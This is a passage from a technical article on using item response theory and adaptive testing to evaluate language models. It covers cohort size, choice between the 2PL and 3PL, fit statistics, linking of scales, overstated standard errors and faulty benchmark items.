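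*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) simulated cohorts of 25 to 1,000 models and estimated all the parameters together. With 100 or more models, the errors in difficulty and discrimination fell roughly as one over the square root of the cohort size, so halving them takes four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't make the cohort larger.

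The situation in the first row of the table arises with new benchmarks, which have no archive of leaderboard results, so the cohort is whatever models somebody can afford to run. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, ran 18 frontier models on more than 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks. They divided the models into three groups of six and fitted an IRT-style model to two groups at a time, so each fit used 12 models. Each fit produced estimates of how similar the items were to one another. The rank correlation between these estimates from different fits averaged 0.92 on the steadiest benchmark and 0.30 on the least steady, and was below 0.7 on many.

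Any two of these fits shared six of their twelve models, so fits to entirely separate cohorts would probably agree even less. But Yao and colleagues used a neural network that learns a vector of numbers for each item, and a single difficulty per item might have been steadier. The instability did make score estimates less accurate. When Yao and colleagues used the fitted similarities to choose 80 prompts, the error in a model's overall score averaged 14.1% of the score, compared with 5.0% when they chose by the similarity of the prompts' text and 8.4% when they chose at random.

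It's hard to give a minimum cohort size that works everywhere. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues found in *Growing Pains* that 25 models gave unstable predictions on a suite of six leaderboard benchmarks and that about 100 were needed. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, 25 were enough. The distribution of ability within the cohort also matters. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) identify distributions that are far from normal as a problem in their own right. Li and colleagues removed the weakest models from the ATLAS cohort partly for this reason.

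Counting models also overstates the evidence if many of them are related. Suppose a cohort of 100 models consists of ten families of ten, and models in the same family tend to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the 100 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 18 independent models. ATLAS drew its thousands of models from a public leaderboard full of fine-tuned variants, so its row in the table overstates the evidence, but nobody has published the correlation needed to calculate by how much.

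Families can also differ in which items they get right. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU records for about 6,500 models and plotted each model's estimated ability against the average probability it gave to the correct answer. In high-school government and politics, the points formed several separate curves, and one consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. So models with the same average could get different ability estimates depending on their family. The curves nearly merged when the average gave more weight to discriminating items, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that the scoring equation forces this, so the merging doesn't show that the family differences are gone.

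The cohort's range limits which models the test can measure. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test that keeps an item only if at least one model in the reference cohort passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Those items work well for models within the cohort's range, but the test may have hardly any items near the level of a model above it. The paper proposes generating harder items during the test and attaching them to the scale. A publisher who can't do that should at least say where the tested model falls relative to the cohort, which for a new frontier model will often be above every model in it.

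### The form of the model and its priors

Developers of adaptive tests for AI fit different formulas. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, so only difficulty varies. Fluid Benchmarking uses the 2PL, and ATLAS uses the 3PL.

The choice can matter a great deal for an individual score. Model B got two of its four items right, and under the 2PL its ability is 1.75 whichever two they were. Now keep the same difficulties, from 1 to 2.5, and give each item a guessing floor of 0.25. If B got the two easiest items right, its maximum-likelihood ability is about 1.34. If it got the two hardest right and missed the two easier ones, its ability is about −0.9, because the 3PL finds that pattern almost as likely from a model that guessed every answer. (Four items is an extreme case, and a longer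 test would rarely produce such a reversal.)

Li and colleagues ran ATLAS with both formulas. The table gives average errors relative to the full bank at the strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1.

| Benchmark | Items: 3PL | Items: 2PL | Ability error: 3PL | Ability error: 2PL | Percentage error: 3PL | Percentage error: 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 198 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
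| TruthfulQA | 48 | 61 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 100 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 135 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 81 | 0.157 | 0.141 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The 2PL has lower ability errors on four of the five benchmarks, but its tests were longer, in one case almost three times as long. The percentage columns are a fairer comparison because the full-bank percentage is the same whichever formula is fitted. In those columns, the 3PL has clearly lower errors on TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag, even with fewer items. GSM8K requires a written-out number, which a model can hardly guess, and the two formulas have about the same error there.

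WinoGrande is the odd case. Its items have two options, so a guessing floor should help there most, yet the 2PL halves the 3PL's percentage error. The 2PL's longer test explains only part of this, since the 2PL with 51 items still beat the 3PL with 70. One possible reason is that the floor can only be estimated from weak models' responses, so a cohort with few models near it gives poor estimates of c. Li and colleagues conclude that the 3PL is optional. A publisher should fit both the 2PL and the 3PL and report how much the scores change.

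The two fits can also lead to different choices of items for the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checks for this by ranking the items on their information at ability 0 under each formula, taking the top half of each ranking, and measuring how much the two halves overlap. For an adaptive test, the check should be repeated at high and low abilities, because the test selects items there too.

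Item priors are assumptions about which difficulties and discriminations are plausible, and they matter most when the answers give little information about an item. If no model in a cohort of 100 gets an item right, the difficulty estimated from the answers alone is infinite, so the finite number in the item bank must come from the prior. With the same normally distributed cohort as before and a = 1, a normal prior with mean 0 gives a most probable difficulty of 3.7 if its standard deviation is 1, and 4.9 if its standard deviation is 2.

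If a new model gets half of such items right, its score will be near 3.7 or 4.9, depending on the width of the prior, which most readers will never see. An auditor can test for this with little effort by refitting the bank with a wider prior and rescoring the same answers. If the top scores move and the middle scores don't, the top of the scale depends on the prior.

### Measuring fit

A fit statistic measures how far an IRT model's predictions are from the cohort's own answers. With 100 items, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers, too many to compare one by one. The M₂ statistic instead uses only the share of models that got each item right and the share that got both items of each pair right. It combines the differences between the observed and predicted shares into one number, allowing for how much those differences would vary by chance.

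For 100 items there are 100 single shares and 4,950 pair shares. A 3PL has 300 parameters, leaving 4,750 degrees of freedom (df). If the model is right, M₂ should be close to 4,750.

No IRT model is exactly right, and M₂ grows with the size of the cohort even when the misfit stays the same. The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, corrects for this:

RMSEA = √(max(M₂ − df, 0) / (N × df))

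where N is the number of models. By the usual conventions, a value below 0.05 means good fit, 0.05 to 0.08 acceptable, 0.08 to 0.10 marginal, and anything above 0.10 poor.

Li and colleagues report RMSEA for ATLAS and for two earlier methods that use IRT with short fixed forms, MetaBench and tinyBenchmarks. Neither paper reported fit statistics, so Li and colleagues calculated the values from the released code.

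| Benchmark | ATLAS | MetaBench | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.057 | 0.052 | 364 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.069 | 0.139 | 371 |
| HellaSwag | 0.048 | 0.050 | 647 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.042 | 507 |
| ARC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 370 |

ATLAS's fit is good or acceptable throughout, but far from perfect. By the formula above, its ARC value implies an M₂ about 14 times what a correct model would produce. MetaBench fits slightly better than ATLAS on WinoGrande and GSM8K but fits badly on TruthfulQA.

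Li and colleagues read the tinyBenchmarks values as severe misfit and blame a calibration that tried to estimate up to 15 separate abilities from only 395 AI models. That may well be the cause, but a value of 364 can't be a measurement of misfit in the ordinary sense. With 395 models, it puts M₂ at about 52 million times its expected value. A single item would be that far off only if the fitted model gave each AI model a one-in-130,000 chance of answering it correctly and all of them did.

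The more likely explanation is that the calculation broke down. Computing M₂ requires inverting a large matrix. When a calibration has too little data to estimate its parameters precisely, that matrix can be close to having no inverse, which magnifies tiny differences. Parameters written under another convention could also break the calculation. *tinyBenchmarks* reports that 100 chosen items predict benchmark scores to within about 2% on average. Errors on individual items can cancel in an average, so this doesn't prove a good fit, but such accuracy would be unlikely if the curves were wrong by a factor of 100,000 or more.

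An auditor can check this by generating artificial answers from the fitted model, so that the fit is perfect by construction, and running the same code on them. If RMSEA doesn't come out near zero, the code or the matrix is at fault and the published value is not evidence about the items. Until somebody does this, it is safest to treat the fit of tinyBenchmarks as unknown.

Even a sensible RMSEA can leave most pairs of items unchecked. Li and colleagues calibrated each benchmark in subsets and averaged the RMSEA values, so M₂ only checked pairs within the same subset. By simple counting, those are about 12% of all pairs on ARC and 2% on HellaSwag. They argue that linking the subsets through a shared set of models makes the statistics reflect the quality of the whole calibration. Linking puts the subsets on one scale, but it doesn't test whether items in different subsets measure the same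 ability.

Fit can also vary within a benchmark, which the average doesn't show. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each MMLU subject separately and checked how well a single ability explained the answers. In high-school psychology, the main pattern of variation across models accounted for 64% of the total and was almost 13 times as large as the next one. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was less than twice as large as the next one. Of the 100 algebra items, 46 had a fitted discrimination of zero, meaning that stronger models were no more likely to get them right. An adaptive algebra test built on that fit would have little information for estimating ability, whatever the RMSEA of MMLU as a whole.

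Finally, the statistic describes the cohort as a whole. A handful of very strong models contributes almost nothing to it, so it can indicate good fit when the item bank fits thousands of middling models well but the strongest few poorly. Finding the individual items responsible for poor fit, including any that are harder for one model family than for another of equal ability, requires different tools.

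### Whether the calibration holds for new models

The obvious test is to calibrate on some models and score others, which Li and colleagues did on ARC in two ways. First, they left out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, whose architecture differs from that of most others, and calibrated on the remaining 3,296. Second, they calibrated on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The table gives the average ability errors.

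| Target standard error | Random split | Mixtral left out | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

For later models the error rose by 31% to 50%. For Mixtral it barely changed, and it fell slightly at the two looser targets. The error in converted percentages rose in both cases, from 3.2–3.4 points to 4.4–4.5.

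Li and colleagues take this as evidence that calibrations carry over reasonably well. The evidence is limited because they left out only one family and tried only one cutoff date, on one benchmark. More importantly, the adaptive and full-bank abilities share the same item difficulties. If every ARC item were 0.3 easier for the later models than calibrated, both abilities would be 0.3 too high and the ability error would be unchanged.

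Converted percentages wouldn't reveal a uniform error either, since abilities and difficulties would be off by the same amount and the predicted chances would still be right. They do reveal uneven errors, where some items have become easier and others haven't, so the rise of about one point is the more informative result, even though it is small. A uniform error still matters to anyone tracking progress, because it inflates the scores of all the later models relative to the earlier ones, even though it doesn't change how the later models rank against each other.

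Models that are better than the whole cohort are a harder test of a fitted model than models that are only newer. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from at most 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with complete results for at least 84 models each. With the models divided at random into known and new ones, every method beat the plain average of a random sample on more than half of the benchmarks. The best method was one of the simplest. It fits a regression from the answers on random items to the full score, and it cut the average error by 37%.

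Then they treated the strongest models as new and let the methods learn only from weaker ones. None of the earlier methods still beat the plain average consistently. Across experiments, the methods' errors grew as a new model's answers became less like those of the known models, while the plain average was about equally accurate for all new models.

None of the 11 methods was an adaptive test. Each gave every new model the same items, and only two used IRT. The one real advantage of an adaptive test here is that it gives a strong model harder items instead of ones it finds trivial. This helps only if the bank contains such items and lists their difficulties correctly, and a cohort of weaker models provides the least information about those items. Zhang and colleagues' results apply more directly to the conversion to percentages, because one of the methods they tested is p-IRT, the formula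 that ATLAS uses.

The only method that kept its advantage for stronger models adapts augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a technique from statistics. It predicts the answers to all the unseen items, checks its predictions on a random sample of items, and corrects the total by the average error. The gains were modest, and they shrank as the gap in ability between the new models and the known ones grew. A publisher can still easily borrow the idea by giving each new model some random items alongside the adaptive ones and comparing the share of random items it gets right with the share the fitted curves predict. With 200 random items and a success rate around 70%, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points, so the check will detect only fairly large miscalibration.

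A calibration can also fail to carry over because the test conditions differ. Takayama and Shimizu compared two sets of MMLU records for 22 models. The Open LLM Leaderboard gave the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and HELM recorded whether its generated answer was right. With the item parameters held fixed, models tended to get higher ability estimates from the HELM records. Most of this difference seems to come from the scoring. A model that puts 60% on the correct option gets 0.6 in the Leaderboard records and usually a full mark in HELM. When Takayama and Shimizu rescored the Leaderboard records to give a full mark whenever the correct option was the most probable one, average accuracy was close to HELM's. Differences remained for individual models and subjects, some in the opposite direction. An adaptive test should therefore use the same prompts and marking rules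 as its bank's calibration, or its publisher should recalibrate the bank.

### Refitting the bank

Sooner or later the bank needs new items and the cohort needs new models, and somebody refits the whole thing. This can change every score, because the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Pick any numbers m and s, with s above zero, and replace

θ with (θ − m)/s, b with (b − m)/s, and a with sa

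Every predicted chance stays the same.

The scale is usually set so that the cohort has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a different cohort produces a different scale. Suppose the new cohort is stronger and more varied, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale. Model B's score changes from 1.75 to 0.79 and Model A's from −0.25 to −0.88, although neither has answered any new questions. The gap between them shrinks from 2.0 to 1.67. If a leaderboard listed B's new score beside another model's old score of 1.0, it would rank the weaker model above B.

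Linking undoes this. It finds the m and s that convert new scores back to the old scale:

θ(old) = s × θ(new) + m

The calculation needs models or items that appear in both calibrations. ATLAS used common models to join its subsets. The average and spread of these models' abilities on the two scales give m and s. This works across time only if the old models can answer the new items, which isn't possible for a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. With common items, called anchors, the same calculation uses the items' difficulties instead.

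Linking goes wrong when an anchor's difficulty changes. Suppose four anchors have old difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the last one has leaked into training data and is now 1.2 easier on the old scale. If the analyst knows that s is 1.2 and uses the anchors only to find m, the leak adds 0.3 to every linked score. If the analyst also estimates s from the four anchors, the estimate is 1.70, and the gap between A and B grows from 2.0 to 2.8. With dozens of anchors, one leaked item would distort a single refit less than this. But leaks tend to affect many items and always make them easier, so if each refit links only to the one before, the errors accumulate, which is called scale drift.

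*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) guards against it in several ways. It first discards any anchor whose parameter estimates did not converge in either period. It then links each period to a single reference period, choosing the m and s that bring the anchors' curves closest together and giving more weight to anchors with more responses. It repeats the link for many plausible sets of item parameters, so that the scores reflect the link's uncertainty. Treating the linking error as separate from the other errors would misstate the uncertainty of any comparison that relies on the link.

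Another safeguard is to choose anchor items for their stability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares versions of the same benchmark in different languages, and anchors on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages. The same rule would work for calibrations from different years. It doesn't help if most items have become easier together, because their ranks would stay the same.

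When Habba and colleagues add a benchmark, they keep the parameters of the existing anchors fixed and estimate only the new items, so the scale stays the same. They tested this on 395 leaderboard models and 428 models with MMLU results, adding benchmarks one at a time. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predicted scores were within 2 to 3 points of the scores from full evaluation on average, and the error did not build up as the suite grew. On the leaderboard suite, the predicted rankings correlated with the full-evaluation rankings at 0.94, the same as when they refitted everything at each step.

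Fixing anchor items chosen to represent the whole range of items worked much better than fixing those with the highest discrimination. This is a warning for adaptive tests, because the items they use most are mainly highly discriminating, and it would be tempting to make those the anchors.

Habba and colleagues added the benchmarks in random order to simulate the passage of time, so their experiment couldn't include the changes that anchors undergo over real time. If a leaked anchor item's difficulty is fixed at its old value, the scale's definition stays the same, but every later model that has seen the item gets an inflated score. Someone still has to re-estimate the anchors periodically to check whether they have changed.

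An ability score is therefore incomplete without a calibration version, because "ability 1.2 on ARC" could refer to many different scales. The version should identify a fixed file of item parameters, the list of models in the cohort, the formula and priors, the prompts and marking rules, and the anchors and constants of any link to an earlier version. The publisher should also keep each model's answer to each item. After a refit, it can rescore the old answers with the new parameters and put every model on the new scale without rerunning any of them.

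## Checking whether the stated margin of error is too small

An adaptive test calculates its standard error from the discriminations in its item bank, but calibration overestimates some of these and underestimates others. If the test drew its items at random, these errors would roughly cancel. But it selects the most informative items, and because information rises with the square of discrimination, it tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated. The stated standard error is therefore smaller than the real one.

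In *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Glas treat adaptive testing as choosing the best subset from many candidates. Any such choice tends to favor candidates that look better than they are because of estimation error, which psychometricians call capitalization on chance.

### How the selection works

Suppose a bank has 500 items at a model's level, all with a true discrimination of 1.4, and calibration adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each estimate. (Calibrating on 100 models would give about that much error for an item in the middle of the scale, even if the analyst knew every model's ability exactly.) The 25 highest discrimination estimates will then average about 2.0.

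An item with a discrimination of 2.0 gives information of 1.0 at its peak, so the 25 items seem to give 25 in total and the stated standard error is 0.20. Each item actually gives only 0.49, so the total is 12.25 and the true standard error is about 0.29. If the errors are normally distributed, a published 95% interval will contain the model's true ability only about 83% of the time.

Understated standard errors can change a ranking. If two models each have a stated standard error of 0.20 and their scores are 0.6 apart, the gap appears to be 2.1 standard errors of the difference, which most readers would accept as real. If the true standard errors are 0.29, the gap is only 1.5. A test that stops at a target standard error will also stop too early. In this example, it would stop after 25 items, but reaching a true standard error of 0.20 takes about 51.

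Much smaller calibration errors can still make a test look more informative than it is. *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019) describes a simulated bank of 100 copies of a single item with a discrimination of 1.4 and a calibration error of only 0.05 in that value. Picking the ten copies that looked most informative overstated the information by 20%. Under the 3PL, the selection also favours items whose guessing floor was underestimated.

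### Results from human testing

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, summarise a simulation that van der Linden and Glas published in 2000. Items calibrated on smaller samples came up more often at every ability level, especially those calibrated on only 250 people. An AI evaluator who adds new items to a bank after trying them on a handful of models should therefore expect the test to select them more often than items tried on more models. In some conditions, 20-item tests drawn from a bank of 1,200 items also had larger actual errors than tests drawn from smaller banks. ATLAS's HellaSwag tests have an even higher ratio of bank size to test length, drawing about 41 items from 5,600.

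Olea and colleagues simulated banks of 197 and 788 items based on a real English grammar test. They calibrated each bank with the 3PL on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people, then gave adaptive and random tests to 1,000 simulated people at each of nine ability levels. With the larger bank and 500 people, the calibration overestimated the discrimination of more than 90% of the items that the adaptive test chose at some middling ability levels, compared with about half of the items in the random tests.

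For abilities between −1 and 2, the adaptive tests' stated information was about 30% too high when the calibration used 500 people, and 12% to 24% too high when it used 1,000. The worst case was close to 40%, which makes the stated standard error about 15% too small. The actual errors in the ability estimates hardly differed between the two calibrations over most of that range, so the problem was mainly in the stated precision, not the scores. These tests had a fixed length. If a test instead stops when it reaches a target precision, overstated information also shortens the test and makes the scores less accurate.

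### Results from language models

Many AI calibrations use far fewer test-takers than Olea and colleagues did. Rivera and colleagues measured the consequences in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models. They split the models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each half, and selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then checked how much of that discrimination those items kept in the second half, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

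| Benchmark | Discrimination retained, no priors | Discrimination retained, with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Both benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The results without priors are so poor because an item can divide a small cohort perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. The log-normal prior on discrimination and the normal prior on the item's intercept prevent this and leave most of the other items' parameters roughly unchanged.

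Overestimating discrimination makes the standard error too small by the same factor. Taken at face value, the AdvBench result without priors means that a test made of those 25 items should state a standard error 3.6 times as large. With priors, the factor is about 1.5 for AdvBench and 1.3 for HarmBench. In the earlier example, discrimination fell from 2.0 to 1.4, keeping 70% of its value, which is roughly what this team got with priors.

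These factors are probably too pessimistic for the finished bank. Each half had at most 96 models, while the final calibration used the whole cohort. The priors also pull the second half's estimates towards the middle, which makes retention look lower than it is. And an adaptive test chooses items near a model's level, which won't always be the 25 steepest in the bank.

The scores held up better than the discriminations, as in the human simulations. When Rivera and colleagues calibrated on three-quarters of the models and tested the rest, about ten adaptive items predicted full scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items. At 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

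### When items depend on each other

Even with perfect item parameters, the stated standard error is too small when answers depend on each other, as with the near-duplicate items described earlier. Suppose n items each have information I, and the residuals (answers minus predicted chances) of each pair of items have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum Σa(u − P), which determines the ability estimate, would be nI with independent answers. Correlation adds ρI for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The variance of the ability estimate is this total divided by (nI)², so the effective information is

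nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The deflation factor, 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), is the share of the summed information that remains after correcting for dependence between items. As the test gets longer, the effective information approaches I/ρ, so no test can provide more information than 1/ρ independent items would.

Even very small residual correlations can make the stated standard error too small. On WinoGrande, Li and colleagues found an average residual correlation of 0.007. In a 70-item test, that removes about a third of the information, so a stated standard error of 0.100 should be 0.122. In an 89-item test on ARC, a correlation of 0.011 removes almost half the information, and the same stated error should be 0.140.

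This correction is rough. It treats all items as equally informative and assumes that a correlation measured across many models applies to the one being tested. It also uses the average correlation over the whole bank, which may be too low for the items an adaptive test gives. Dependent items can raise one another's estimated discrimination, and an adaptive test would then favour them.

### Stated and observed error in ATLAS

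ATLAS can stop a test once the stated standard error reaches 0.1. If errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the ability estimates from these tests should be off by about 0.08 on average. On WinoGrande, they differed from the ability estimated with the full question bank by an average of 0.155.

The table compares the five benchmarks at this target. Its last column uses full-bank abilities that Li and colleagues recalculated with the adaptive test's own scoring method.

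| Benchmark | Average residual correlation | Standard error after deflation | Average error | Average error, same scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.007 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.136 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.011 | 0.123 | 0.064 | 0.072 |
| HellaSwag | 0.004 | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.087 |
| GSM8K | 0.002 | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.138 |
| ARC | 0.011 | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

The scoring method explains nearly all of the gap on HellaSwag but little of it on WinoGrande and GSM8K, where the errors are still about 1.7 times what they should be. Dependence between items doesn't explain the pattern either, since the two benchmarks with the highest correlations have errors close to 0.08. (That doesn't clear those two benchmarks. Dependence that runs through the whole bank affects the adaptive and full-bank scores alike, so comparing them can't reveal it.)

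A minority of models with very large errors probably accounts for much of what remains. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 0.012 for the average WinoGrande error over 521 test models, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.27 for the sizes of the individual errors. Normally distributed errors with the same average size would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives about 0.05, as normal errors would. Li and colleagues point out that ATLAS agrees well with the full bank in the high-ability range on WinoGrande, so the large errors may belong mainly to weaker models. Some tests may also have hit the 500-item limit before reaching the target, and an honest publisher would state a larger standard error for those anyway.

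Longer tests barely reduced the ability error on WinoGrande, as with the percentage error. The ability error was 0.166 with 37 items and 0.155 with 70. Purely random error would have fallen by about a quarter, so the fitted curves are again a likely cause. Capitalization on chance is probably a minor cause, because the calibration used 4,680 models, although many were related.

The stated error also depends on the IRT formula. On WinoGrande, the 2PL needed almost three times as many items as the 3PL to reach the same stated error of 0.1. A publisher who reports "±0.1" is relying on one formula's estimate of how much information each answer provides.

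### Correcting the standard error

Regularized calibration, which means fitting the item bank with priors like those Rivera and colleagues used, should be the default for cohorts of a few hundred models or fewer. It needs the least extra compute of the remedies, almost none, but it also lowers the estimated discrimination of items that really are excellent. It isn't sufficient on its own, since Olea and colleagues used priors in all their calibrations and still found information overstated by 30%.

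A split-half check shows how much the items' discrimination is still overstated. If the items on a test keep 70% of their discrimination in the other half of the cohort, dividing a stated standard error of 0.20 by 0.7 gives a corrected value of 0.29. Each model family should stay in one half, because near-copies in both halves would repeat the same chance patterns and make the items look more stable than they are.

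The parameters from one half can also be used to choose the items, and those from the other half to score the answers. If an item's discrimination is overestimated by chance in the first half, that error does not carry over to the scoring. The drawback is that the scoring parameters are noisier, with errors about 40% larger than if they were calibrated on the full cohort.

Another approach includes the uncertainty in the item parameters in the score's margin of error. The analyst draws a plausible set of parameters for the whole bank, rescores the same answers, and repeats this a few hundred times. The total variance is the average squared standard error plus the variance of the scores across draws. If the standard error is 0.20 in each draw and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across draws, the total standard error is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22.

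A bootstrap can produce the draws by resampling the cohort's models and refitting the bank each time. Takayama and Shimizu used 200 resamples in their simulations, and the resulting standard errors closely matched the actual spread of the estimates. They also derived a formula that did about as well without refitting. Both methods assume that models are independent when estimating item errors, and that items are independent when estimating ability errors. On adaptive tests specifically, draws centred on inflated discriminations widen the interval without removing the inflation, so draws work best when the calibration is regularized.

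Changing how the test picks items reduces the problem at its source. Olea and colleagues tried choosing the item closest in difficulty to the current ability estimate, ignoring discrimination. This nearly eliminated the overstatement but greatly increased the errors in the ability estimates. A "progressive" rule, which starts out nearly random and gives item information more weight as the test goes on, cut the share of overestimated items by 5% to 10% at most ability levels with no loss of accuracy. Another method, a-stratified selection, saves the most discriminating items for late in the test. It did well in a 2002 dissertation by Willse that Olea and colleagues describe. However, *a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* warns that earlier comparisons with maximum-information selection treated estimated item parameters as true.

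ATLAS chooses at random among the five most informative items, but this is unlikely to help much, because in a bank of a thousand items all five may rank that high partly by luck. Veldkamp and Verschoor instead subtract an allowance for calibration error from each item's information, subtracting the most from the items that look best. In their simulations, the impact was smaller than they expected.

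The most direct test is to check whether the published intervals contain the correct score as often as they should. This requires models that were not used in the calibration.

1. Give each held-out model the adaptive test and a large random set of items that its adaptive test did not use.
2. Estimate its ability separately from each set, with the same scoring method.
3. Divide the difference between the two estimates by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their stated standard errors.
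4. Count how many of these ratios fall between −1.96 and 1.96. If the stated errors are right, about 95% will.

Using separate items for the two scores keeps an error in one item's parameters from entering both and cancelling out. Running models on the random sets takes most of the compute, but a leaderboard with archived answers can do the whole check without running any model. With 100 held-out models, the coverage figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect true coverage of 83% but not to tell 92% from 95%. The publisher should also check weak, middling and strong models separately, because good overall coverage can hide a group of models whose intervals are far too narrow. If the ratios in a group have a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 1, multiplying that group's stated standard errors by 1.4 is a reasonable correction.

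## Finding questions that do not fit the model

Any large item bank contains faulty items. The answer key may be wrong, the wording may allow two answers, or the question may have leaked into training data. If the key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer lose the same mark on a fixed form. In an adaptive test, only one of them may be given the item, and then the whole error is added to the difference between their scores, as with a miscalibrated difficulty.

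Faulty items can distort scores on a fixed form too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the questions were revised. When an answer key is wrong, models that happen to match it gain on those that answer correctly.

### What one wrong mark does to a score

The 2PL estimate is the ability at which Σ a(u − P) = 0. Changing one answer from right to wrong lowers this sum by the item's discrimination a. The estimate then has to fall until the sum is zero again, and each unit of ability changes the sum by about I(θ), the total information of the test. So

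change in θ ≈ a / I(θ)

If all n items have the same discrimination and sit at the model's level, the total information is na²/4. The change is then 4/(na), and the standard error is 2/(a√n). Dividing one by the other gives

change in standard errors ≈ 2/√n

One wrong mark therefore moves the score by 0.32 standard errors on a 40-item test and by 0.63 on a 10-item test.

Model B from the four-item example is a demanding check on the formula because its test is so short. B got two items right, which gives an estimated ability of 1.75 and total information of 0.928. If the marker wrongly rejects one of those answers, the formula predicts that the estimate will fall by 1.08. The exact fall is larger, 1.18, to about 0.57, because B's items are less informative at lower abilities. This reduces B's lead over A from 2.0 to 0.82.

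A longer test reduces the effect of a single marking error, but not the effect of errors that occur at a constant rate. If a fraction f of all answers are correct but marked wrong, the score falls by about 4f/a at any test length, while the stated standard error shrinks as the test gets longer. With a = 1 and 5% of answers mismarked this way, the score is 0.2 too low, which is 0.63 standard errors after 40 items and one standard error after 100.

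### The direction of each fault

| Fault | Trace in the answers | Effect on a model that gets the item |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Strong models fail more often than weak ones | Score too low if the model knows the answer |
| Ambiguous wording | Success barely depends on ability | Too high or too low, by chance |
| Leaked item | Newer models succeed more often than predicted | Too high |
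| Near-duplicates | The residuals of two items rise and fall together | Either direction, with too small a standard error |
| Item favours a model family | One family's residuals mostly have the same sign | Too high for that family, too low for others |

A wrong answer key does less harm if it was already there at calibration. Weak models that guess will sometimes match the wrong key, while strong models that know the answer won't, so the success curve falls as ability rises. The fitted discrimination is then negative, or close to zero if the software doesn't allow negative values. Since the influence of an answer is a/I(θ), an item with a discrimination near zero barely moves the score. An item does more harm if it has good parameters and is later marked wrongly, for example after a change to the code that reads the answers.

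Leaked items inflate scores more on an adaptive test than on a fixed form. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a large bank, spread evenly over all difficulties, and every item has a = 1. The adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the model gets half the items right. Since the model always gets the memorised items right, it needs only 37.5% of the others, a rate it reaches on items 0.51 above its true ability. The adaptive test therefore overstates its ability by 0.51, while a fixed form of items at its true level would overstate it by 0.41. With 30% memorised, the adaptive test overstates ability by 0.92 and the fixed form by 0.62. With half memorised, the adaptive estimate climbs until the bank has no harder items left.

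Leaks are also hard to spot from an adaptive test's own records. ATLAS gives each model about 70 of its 1,045 WinoGrande items, so the average item goes to 7% of models. Detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in an item's success rate takes about 100 answers, and the average item would get that many only after about 1,500 models had been tested. Giving some items at random, or running the full bank on a few new models, would collect those answers sooner.

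Near-duplicate questions make the standard error too small, and they also multiply the effect of any other fault they share. If an adaptive test picks three versions of a question whose answer key is wrong, a model that knows the answer is marked wrong three times, which lowers its score by 0.95 standard errors on a 40-question test. The simplest protection is to group the versions and let each test use only one question per group.

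### Finding wrong answer keys

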